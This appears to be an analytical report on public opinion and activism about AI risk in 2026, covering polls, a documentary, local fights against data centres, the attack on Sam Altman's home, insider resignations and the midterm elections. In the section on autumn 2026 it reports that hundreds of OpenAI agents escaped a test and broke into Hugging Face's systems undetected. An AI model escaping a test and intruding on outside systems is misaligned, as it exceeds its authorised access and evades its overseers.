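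Some of the students' more striking answers partly reflect their greater willingness to give an opinion. For example, 34% of students expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. But only 10% of students said they didn't know, compared with 31% of the public. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures are 38% of students and 32% of the public, so the gap shrinks by about half.

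The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. King's College London measured opinion only once, at the start of a new series, so its figures can't show whether young people in Britain have soured on AI. Pew's surveys show that young Americans' enthusiasm has more than halved in five years, but the young are still more excited than the old, by 11% to 4%. A poll that asked Americans only about AI's benefits might well find that the young are the most positive age group.

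Students are also an unusual group of young people, since 77% use AI for their studies at least a few times a month and users tend to like AI more. Averages for students also combine two rather different groups, as 52% of the men thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 38% of the women. More women said AI tools had made their ability to think worse (46%) than better (26%), while the reverse was true of men. The German pupils who described AI resignation also worried about getting dumber, so some young people may be souring on AI because of what they notice when they use it.

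The students were optimistic, and they supported regulation slightly less than the public did. Among them, 27% said that companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm, compared with 13% of the public. Still, 63% of the students preferred close regulation, as did 66% of the public.

Among students, 55% had done a task without AI to keep up a skill, and 40% had looked for work they thought AI was less likely to affect.

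Some young people settle for getting used to the situation. In *Young life*, a column for Prospect magazine, Garnett, who is 26, writes about recently losing a job for the second time. She can imagine AI leaving large numbers of people without work, and decides she has no choice but to learn to live with uncertainty. Her parents remind her that they grew up under the threat of nuclear war and survived. That may be comforting, but they can say it only because the war didn't happen. Her calm looks much like resignation, although she found a new job within weeks and sounds more resilient than defeated.

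### The apocaloptimist

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* was released in March 2026. Near the end, co-director Daniel Roher uses the word "apocaloptimist", a blend of "apocalyptic" and "optimist", for people who expect both wonders and disaster from AI.

According to The Bulwark's review, *How to Be Optimistic About the AI Apocalypse*, the film begins with the fear. Roher watches AI learn to make pictures and write scripts, and wonders whether he is obsolete. Critics of AI then describe their visions of doom, which take up roughly the first third of the film. Roher, shown panicking on top of an animated mountain of anxiety, calls in the optimists, who tell him AI could help cure cancer and make everyone richer and freer.

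This hope is about AI's benefits, not about making AI safer. A viewer who believed both the critics and the optimists would have good reason to feel torn, but would still need to hear what anyone could do to get the cures and avoid disaster. The review mentions no action for viewers to take.

The Bulwark's reviewer, who claimed to be a longtime apocaloptimist, thought the film's swings between terror and hope suited the times. But the reviewer found the optimists unconvincing because they assumed that people want to become their best selves. The reviewer expects many people with nothing they need to do to sink into passive entertainment, and felt increasingly pessimistic. Pessimism about human nature is especially unhelpful for getting people to act, since no law or company policy would fix human nature. However, the reviewer's pessimism came partly from deepfakes and a second documentary,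 about misogynist internet personalities, and one critic's reaction is weak evidence of how audiences felt.

To measure the film's effect properly, researchers would need to run a randomised experiment and ask viewers a month later what they had done about AI. Johanna's mixed article also moved from fear to hope, but its hope was about reducing the risks, so her results may not apply to the film.

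Someone can expect both outcomes and want neither, so an apocaloptimist doesn't necessarily hold the adventure view. Pew's middle answer, equally concerned and excited, is closer to apocaloptimism. About a third of Americans under 30 chose it in 2026, compared with more than 40% in 2021. If that answer is a fair proxy, young Americans were moving away from apocaloptimism when the word appeared in cinemas.

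### Fighting the building down the road

Much of the opposition to AI in 2026 was to data centres, which hold the computers that train and run AI models. They use a great deal of electricity and often water. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% who were strongly opposed, while 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral.

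Opposition may then have grown quickly. Semafor's *California city bans data center construction as opposition grows nationwide* cites a pollster who found 71% opposed to a data centre near their homes, up from 42% nine months earlier. Annenberg's overall figure was far lower, but 70% of its respondents who weren't neutral were opposed. Public opinion could have been much the same in both polls if the pollster gave people less opportunity to be neutral, though that wouldn't explain the rise from 42% to 71% in the pollster's own results.

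Residents also stopped some projects. In February 2026, hundreds of people packed a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, to object to a planned data centre. The council cancelled it and voted for a park on the site instead, as Common Dreams' *'A Big F\*ck You to Big Tech'* reports. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first American city to ban data centres permanently by popular vote, with 86% in favour, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in California City Become First in US to Approve Permanent Ban*. The same article cites a Financial Times estimate that local opposition had blocked or stalled projects worth at least $156 billion since 2025.

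The campaign in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a town of 6,600 people, shows how residents can organise one of these votes. In June 2026 a developer proposed a $900 million project there, with data centres and a gas power plant. Tom's Guide's *A town of 6,600 people took on a $900 million AI data* reports that a resident posted a local newspaper story on Facebook and hundreds of people shared it. Angela Huffman, whose family farms nearby, contacted the resident, and they started a group that grew to about 700 members. Residents went to public meetings, requested government records and questioned officials.

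They thought they needed 155 signatures to put a ban on the ballot and collected 301. Then they learned that the requirement was higher and that officials had rejected many of their signatures. Hours before the deadline they were still 20 short. They evidently collected the rest, because almost 77% of voters approved the ban on 3 November.

Whalen (2026) reports in *Voters across the country reject data centers* that dozens of other communities voted on restrictions at about the same time. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years.

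### Does a nearby target make people feel able to act?

These campaigns had three things that campaigns about existential risk usually lack: a specific site, nearby public meetings held by the people making the decision, and the clear prospect that a "no" would stop the project, at least in that town. In terms of Witte's model, residents had both a threat and a remedy that clearly worked.

Each person also had much more influence on the outcome. If we count each of the last 20 signatures in Upper Sandusky as a one-in-20 chance of getting the ban onto the ballot, that is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million chance that a letter added to passing a national safety law in the earlier invented example. The United States also has about 50,000 times as many people as Upper Sandusky. So if the ban and the law would do each person equal good, the signature and the letter are worth about the same to somebody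 who cares about everyone equally. The signature is worth far more to somebody thinking mainly about her own water supply, which may be why people who would never write to a senator about AI turn up at a council meeting.

These cases can't establish that local campaigns raise efficacy, because nobody asked the residents how effective they felt before and after. The people who start such campaigns may have felt able to act all along. Huffman is not a typical resident, since she is president of Farm Action, a national nonprofit that campaigns on corporate power. Journalists also like to write about small towns that beat big companies, so we hear less about the towns that lost.

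Huffman's account adds to the usual explanations of why people stay out of politics. Many residents were at first uncomfortable speaking publicly, especially if a newspaper might quote them or a neighbour might take offence. They may have worried more about whether they could bear the social consequences than about whether speaking would work. A group of 700 neighbours probably eases that worry more than any fact about how politicians respond to letters.

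### Are these campaigns about AI risk?

Local opponents of data centres mostly object to the effects on their area rather than to AI. A data centre would make just as much noise if it ran only payroll software. The reasons listed in the Monterey Park measure were air quality, drinking water, public health and the price of electricity and water, and people in New Brunswick raised similar objections. In Upper Sandusky, residents were already worried about the demands of a large new soybean processing plant.

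Developers could therefore meet most of these objections without making AI any safer, by paying for their own power, recycling the water and building ten miles from the nearest house. If a town banned a project, they could move it to another town, and the ban would have almost no effect on how fast companies develop AI. If enough places refused, construction would become slower and more expensive, which might slow AI down a little as a side effect.

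Local opposition to data centres does have some connection to broader concerns about AI. Semafor describes it as part of a wider turn against AI, with young people the most strongly opposed. If the objections were only about noise and property values, one would expect older homeowners to lead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres nationwide "until strong national safeguards are in place". Those safeguards would cover workers, privacy and civil rights as well as the environment, so the bill ties data centre construction to broader rules on AI.

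Trippenbach and colleagues argue for leading with everyday harms because people will act on them, and that pressure will lead to rules against the larger dangers. The campaigns support the first claim, since people have acted on harms to their own towns in numbers that warnings of extinction have rarely produced. The second has yet to be shown. Once a council bans a building, its voters have what they asked for, and many of them may stop campaigning.

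### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he had travelled there to kill a chief executive. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson.

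His motives remain in dispute, though the two accounts of his state of mind could both be true. According to court filings, he called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". His lawyer says he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger and was having a mental health crisis. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

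Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a possible shooting near Altman's house, but the incident is weak evidence of anything about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) treats it as a second attack on Altman, but notes that police neither gave a motive nor mentioned him. Gizchina's *Two attacks near Sam Altman's home in 48 hours* reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the house was the target.

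Two campaign groups, Pause AI and Stop AI, condemned the violence and said that the man accused of the first attack had never been a member. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public forum over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

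Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. She also pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, violence.

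Neither the two cases nor the experiments on framing can settle this. If a warning of extinction drove one listener in a million to violence, a study of 10,000 people would almost certainly miss it, but a campaign that reached a hundred million would produce about a hundred attackers. The same campaign might also persuade far more people to do something peaceful and useful. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That is plausible for someone who is frightened and looking for a way to help, but probably less so for someone having a psychotic episode.

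## September to December 2026: warnings from inside AI companies and the public's response

In the autumn of 2026, people who build AI gave the public much the same warning campaigners had given for years. The events began in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew about the break-in at first, and that OpenAI disclosed it over the summer.

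In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He said the companies were in an uncontrolled race to build superhuman systems that improve themselves. He also said their executives spoke calmly in public but were very frightened in private, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreed with the warning and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

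Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Coxon's warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". It reports that afterwards, on the weekend of 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to slow development and politicians began calling for laws. Elon Musk, one of the three, has also said that his philosophy is to enjoy the ride.

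Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reports that on Monday 14 September President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". He has also called the warnings about AI a "hoax". The House of Representatives soon went home until after the November elections.

This period somewhat resembled one of the framing experiments, but on a national scale and without a control group. The public heard from insiders about a real incident and a frightening forecast. They also heard about a remedy, a slowdown, but only companies and governments could carry it out, and the president opposed it.

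### How many Americans feared extinction?

Depending on the poll, 33%, 63% or 73% of Americans thought that AI might wipe out humanity or were concerned that it could. The 63% comes from an online survey of 2,064 adults that the firm Public First conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September. It combines three groups reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026): 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

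Quinnipiac University reported on 30 September that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The lowest figure comes from a mid-October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos of 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

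As with the polls on excitement, these polls nearly agree if we count only the firmest answers. In Politico's poll 37% saw at least a significant risk, in Quinnipiac's 38% were very concerned, and in ABC's 33% saw a high risk. So about a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously. Another quarter to a third are uneasy about it, and whether the headline figure includes them depends on the pollster's wording.

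The 17% who expect near-certain destruction are hard to take at face value. They would represent about 45 million adults, and so many people who thought humanity was finished would probably be more conspicuous. Some may have chosen the most extreme answer to express strong dislike of AI. Americans were also unusually likely to choose it. Public First asked the same question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives an average of 12% across all six countries, which implies about 11% in the other five.

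Extinction was also the risk that the fewest people in ABC's poll rated as high. It came well behind AI hacking secure computers (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people becoming unable to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater inequality (54%). In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found the same order. This is slightly surprising so soon after the news that agents had hacked a company without anyone telling them to, but people have much more experience of human criminals.

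### Stop, slow down or carry on

Pollsters also asked what should happen to the pace of AI development. The table includes an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | Choice on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause because AI is good enough already, or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
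| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for American AI companies, including stopping and slowing | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for stopping was much lower in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could choose to slow down instead. CBS News also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Many of those who chose a pause in Politico's poll seem to have wanted caution, and took the more cautious of the two options. Politico's wording may also have put some people off choosing a pause. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the pause option included the claim that AI is good enough now, and a worried person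 hoping for a cancer drug might not agree.

Many Americans want both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China, which is hard to do unless China slows down too. In the CBS News survey, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also favoured a slower pace. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important, against 23% for staying ahead of the rest of the world. Despite that result, voters probably wouldn't reward a politician who slowed AI down and then lost the lead.

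(The number 73% turns up four times in these polls, for four different opinions. Besides those who put safety first, who were concerned about human survival and who saw a high risk of hacking, it is the share who worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Anyone who half-remembers that "73% of Americans" think something about AI should look it up.)

### What the warnings changed

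Comparing figures from different pollsters can mislead. In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's September figure, published after the warnings, was 64%. The lower figure doesn't show that Coxon's resignation reassured people, because the two polls had different samples and probably different wordings.

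Chapman University's survey of American fears is also easy to misread. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that AI entered the top ten fears for the first time, with 52% afraid that it would harm the political process and 50% that it would harm the economy. But Chapman interviewed people in April, months before the break-in, and had not asked specifically about AI in earlier years.

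Questions that one pollster repeats are much better evidence, and they moved little:

| Repeated question | Before the warnings | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August | 39%, September |
| Trust neither party to handle AI (ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos) | About half, April | 49%, October |

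The figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. However, the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be due to chance.

Views of harm had changed much more in the year before these events. Quinnipiac's figure for March 2026 was 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Perhaps most of the people who could easily become negative about AI had already done so. The question is also about daily life, and someone could fully believe Coxon's warning without changing their mind about whether a chatbot will be useful to them.

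There are some signs that fear of catastrophe itself has grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The increase among liberals took place over three years, so we can't tell how much of it happened in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the week after the companies' pledges, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

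Fear of extinction therefore seems to be turning into a partisan opinion, which it wasn't in 2023. The three answers together account for 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Kamala Harris's voters, and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause, compared with 58% of Harris voters. The Blaze emphasises how closely the two sides agree, and the same share of each, 17%, did expect near-certain destruction. The figures for Trump voters are still high, given that the president calls the danger a hoax.

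### The mood of the times

The philosopher Émile Torres published the essay *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* on 13 September. In about 2017, before ChatGPT existed, Torres had asked a friend, a political scientist, how he was, and the title is the friend's answer.

In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) uses "existential mood" to mean a public mood that comes from the answers people take for granted to questions about human extinction: whether it can happen, how likely it is, whether it is becoming more likely, whether it could happen soon, whether it is inevitable in the long run, and what might cause it. When a society's usual answers change, its mood changes too, even among people who rarely think about the questions.

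Torres argues that for most of Western history nearly everybody assumed humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought that people would all disappear one day but would later come back. Christians expected the world to end and humanity to survive it. In the 19th century the decline of religious belief made extinction thinkable, and in the 1850s the second law of thermodynamics made it look certain, since the Earth would eventually become too cold to live on. Torres finds the resulting gloom in the 1903 essay *A Free Man's Worship*, in which Bertrand Russell laments that everything people have achieved will be buried in the ruins of the universe.

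A Victorian who despaired about the heat death of the universe was right that nothing could be done, but it was so far off that it hardly mattered. Coxon, by contrast, gave a date within most people's lifetimes, and the danger he warned of comes from companies that a government could stop. Resignation makes much less sense here, though the feeling of doom might be quite similar. Torres lists no question about whether people could prevent extinction, although the list is open-ended. Two people who answered all the listed questions identically could still behave very differently if only one of them thought a treaty was possible.

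Torres reconstructs a mood from poems and essays, so it is mainly the mood of people who write them. Polls can now show whether the public shares it, and in September 2026 the public was divided. In each of the six countries Politico surveyed, between 22% and 33% thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was very low or non-existent.

*No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes the mood from the perspective of someone who shares it. The writer spends the summer addicted to articles about climate disaster, reading them like a serialised horror novel. When the weather cools, AI researchers announce that everyone will die of something else. The writer calls the new feeling "AI-xiety" and copes by trying not to think about it, the heat, or videos of robots kicking engineers. The writer finds no relief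 on Instagram, where the first thing in the feed is a warning about apocalyptic fascism.

The column is a joke, but the extended parallel process model predicts the same behaviour in people who see a serious threat and no remedy. The writer also doubts that so much alarm helps any cause and worries that it mostly spreads panic. Hoes and Gilardi found that people can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. The columnist's experience suggests that someone worried about three possible apocalypses may stop reading about all of them, a drawback that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would miss.

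In October the newsletter Tangle published *What to do when you think the world is ending* (2026), an essay by a reader, Lily Aninger. The full title adds "and you can't do anything", and the subtitle describes the essay as a guide to having a good time in the face of death and the collapse of society. Aninger begins with the sudden death of her father's best friend the day after his 58th birthday, so her subject is much wider than AI, but the title resembles Musk's account of how he came to enjoy the ride.

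Essays like these are poor evidence of how common the mood was. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he mentioned the film *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know," he said. "It's going to evolve." That is almost a definition of AI resignation, and it came from someone who wasn't writing a column, though he is only one man.

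### Marches and letters

The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is a large share for a story about industry policy, although some may have seen only a headline. Few of the 69% seem to have done more than follow the news, at least in ways that anyone counted.

On 17 September, five days after the companies' pledges, protesters marched from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that there were "dozens" of them. They wanted a pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency, and chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement. About 43,000 people were in the city that week for a software conference where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were speaking.

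Earlier marches by the same campaign had been larger. Nearly 200 people marched in March, according to the organiser, Michaël Trazzi. For the march on 11 July, Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports over 200. The July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday, which could explain much of the drop. Even so, if alarm reliably led people to protest, more than dozens would probably have marched in September, in the city where the companies are based and in the week when their own leaders were asking to slow down.

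Sixty-nine percent of American adults is roughly 185 million people. If one in 10,000 of them had marched, there would have been 18,500 marchers.

Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds of people marched for a pause in London in late November. More than 300 had marched in February, but "hundreds" is too vague to show whether the movement had grown. Three of the November marchers told reporters that they feared human extinction, so some people evidently respond to that fear by acting. One of the three, aged 33, twice remarked on how much it sounded like science fiction.

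The July march in San Francisco also included people who like AI. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher, supports its potential but thinks companies are moving too fast to understand what they are building. She said marches might not change much by themselves but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

The public traces of such contact are small. Resistbot, a service that sends people's letters to officials, hosts open letters that anyone can sign. *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, which someone named Kelly started on 30 September, asks Congress to temporarily ban superintelligence and require kill switches. It had 135 signatures by early October. *No More Blank Checks for AI*, from late October, had 86. These are two of many letters on one website, and an unpublicized letter will get few signatures whatever its subject. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter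 calling for a pause, which made the news in many countries, got more than 33,700.

5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* cites the company leaders' warnings and helps people phone their representatives. The site listed this campaign second among its main issues, and a separate one for a kill-switch law eighth, so its organisers apparently expected interest. The site doesn't give the number of calls. None of these sources has figures on donations either, so it's possible that many worried people quietly gave money.

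In November, a group of nonprofits sued AI companies. A lawsuit needs only a few organisations and their lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what the public was willing to do.

### AI at the midterms

Voting is the form of action most people take anyway, and the 3 November midterm elections came less than two months after the warnings. According to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac found that nearly three quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter AI guardrails.

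AI was a middling issue for voters in the 2026 midterms. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI came 11th, with 44% calling it very important, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of government. The economy came first with 84%. People can prefer the candidate who is more careful about AI and still base their vote on other issues, such as food prices.

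Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, up from 43% in January, before the war with Iran. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. To change many votes that autumn, a warning about 2030 would have had to compete with concern about petrol prices.

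AI mattered to 54% of Democratic supporters and 34% of Republican ones. Voters who cared about it might have struggled to know what to do, since half the country trusted neither party on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was unhappy with Trump's handling of AI, told the Associated Press that she didn't think Democrats would do better. "You're all just sitting there," she said of politicians in Washington. To someone with that view, voting seems unlikely to help, so it has low response efficacy.

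CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in its exit poll that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. But when CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick their most important issue from a list, they most often chose the economy and the state of democracy. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres and related projects, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

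Many of the campaigns had begun months before the September warnings, so the warnings should not be credited with those results. In an August survey described in the same article, 65% of respondents already opposed data centres in their communities. When respondents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

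Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres as separate forms of hostility to AI. The reasons people gave in August support that separation. But in the exit poll, voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centres near them, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Both sets of results can be true if people who dislike AI are more willing to believe the worst about a data centre's water use.

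The movement against data centers is far larger than the one that marched in San Francisco. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a website that counts at least 268 local groups in 37 states, with more than 300,000 people between them. The count comes from a site devoted to the opposition, and joining a group may mean only joining a Facebook page. But if only one in a hundred had ever gone to a meeting, that would still be 3,000 people, several times as many as marched in San Francisco all year.

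### Alarm, action and withdrawal

Most people followed the news, which suggests that the warnings did not make people withdraw on a large scale. Some of the 31% who hadn't followed it may have been avoiding it, like the columnist in Il Foglio, but many were presumably busy. The published results of these polls don't show whether anyone stopped reading about AI because it was too upsetting, or whether more people felt they had no say than in May, when Verasight found that nearly four fifths of Americans felt that way, so resignation could have risen without the polls showing it.

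The alarm drew a lot of attention but little recorded action from the public. The most likely explanation is that most people were worried, wanted someone to make rules, and saw nothing useful they could do themselves. The contrast with data centres fits this explanation, though residents' worries about their own water and electricity bills could also account for it.

The warnings had a much quicker effect on politicians. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of members of Congress promoted proposals within days of Coxon's resignation. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency like those for aviation and nuclear energy, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, thought most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher.

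Politicians may have been responding to the polls, or to what they expected the polls to find. They can hardly have been responding to the marches, which were tiny. A worried public can therefore have some influence without doing anything, as long as politicians believe it might vote on its worries. By October, Pew had reported that only 44% of voters considered AI very important to their vote.
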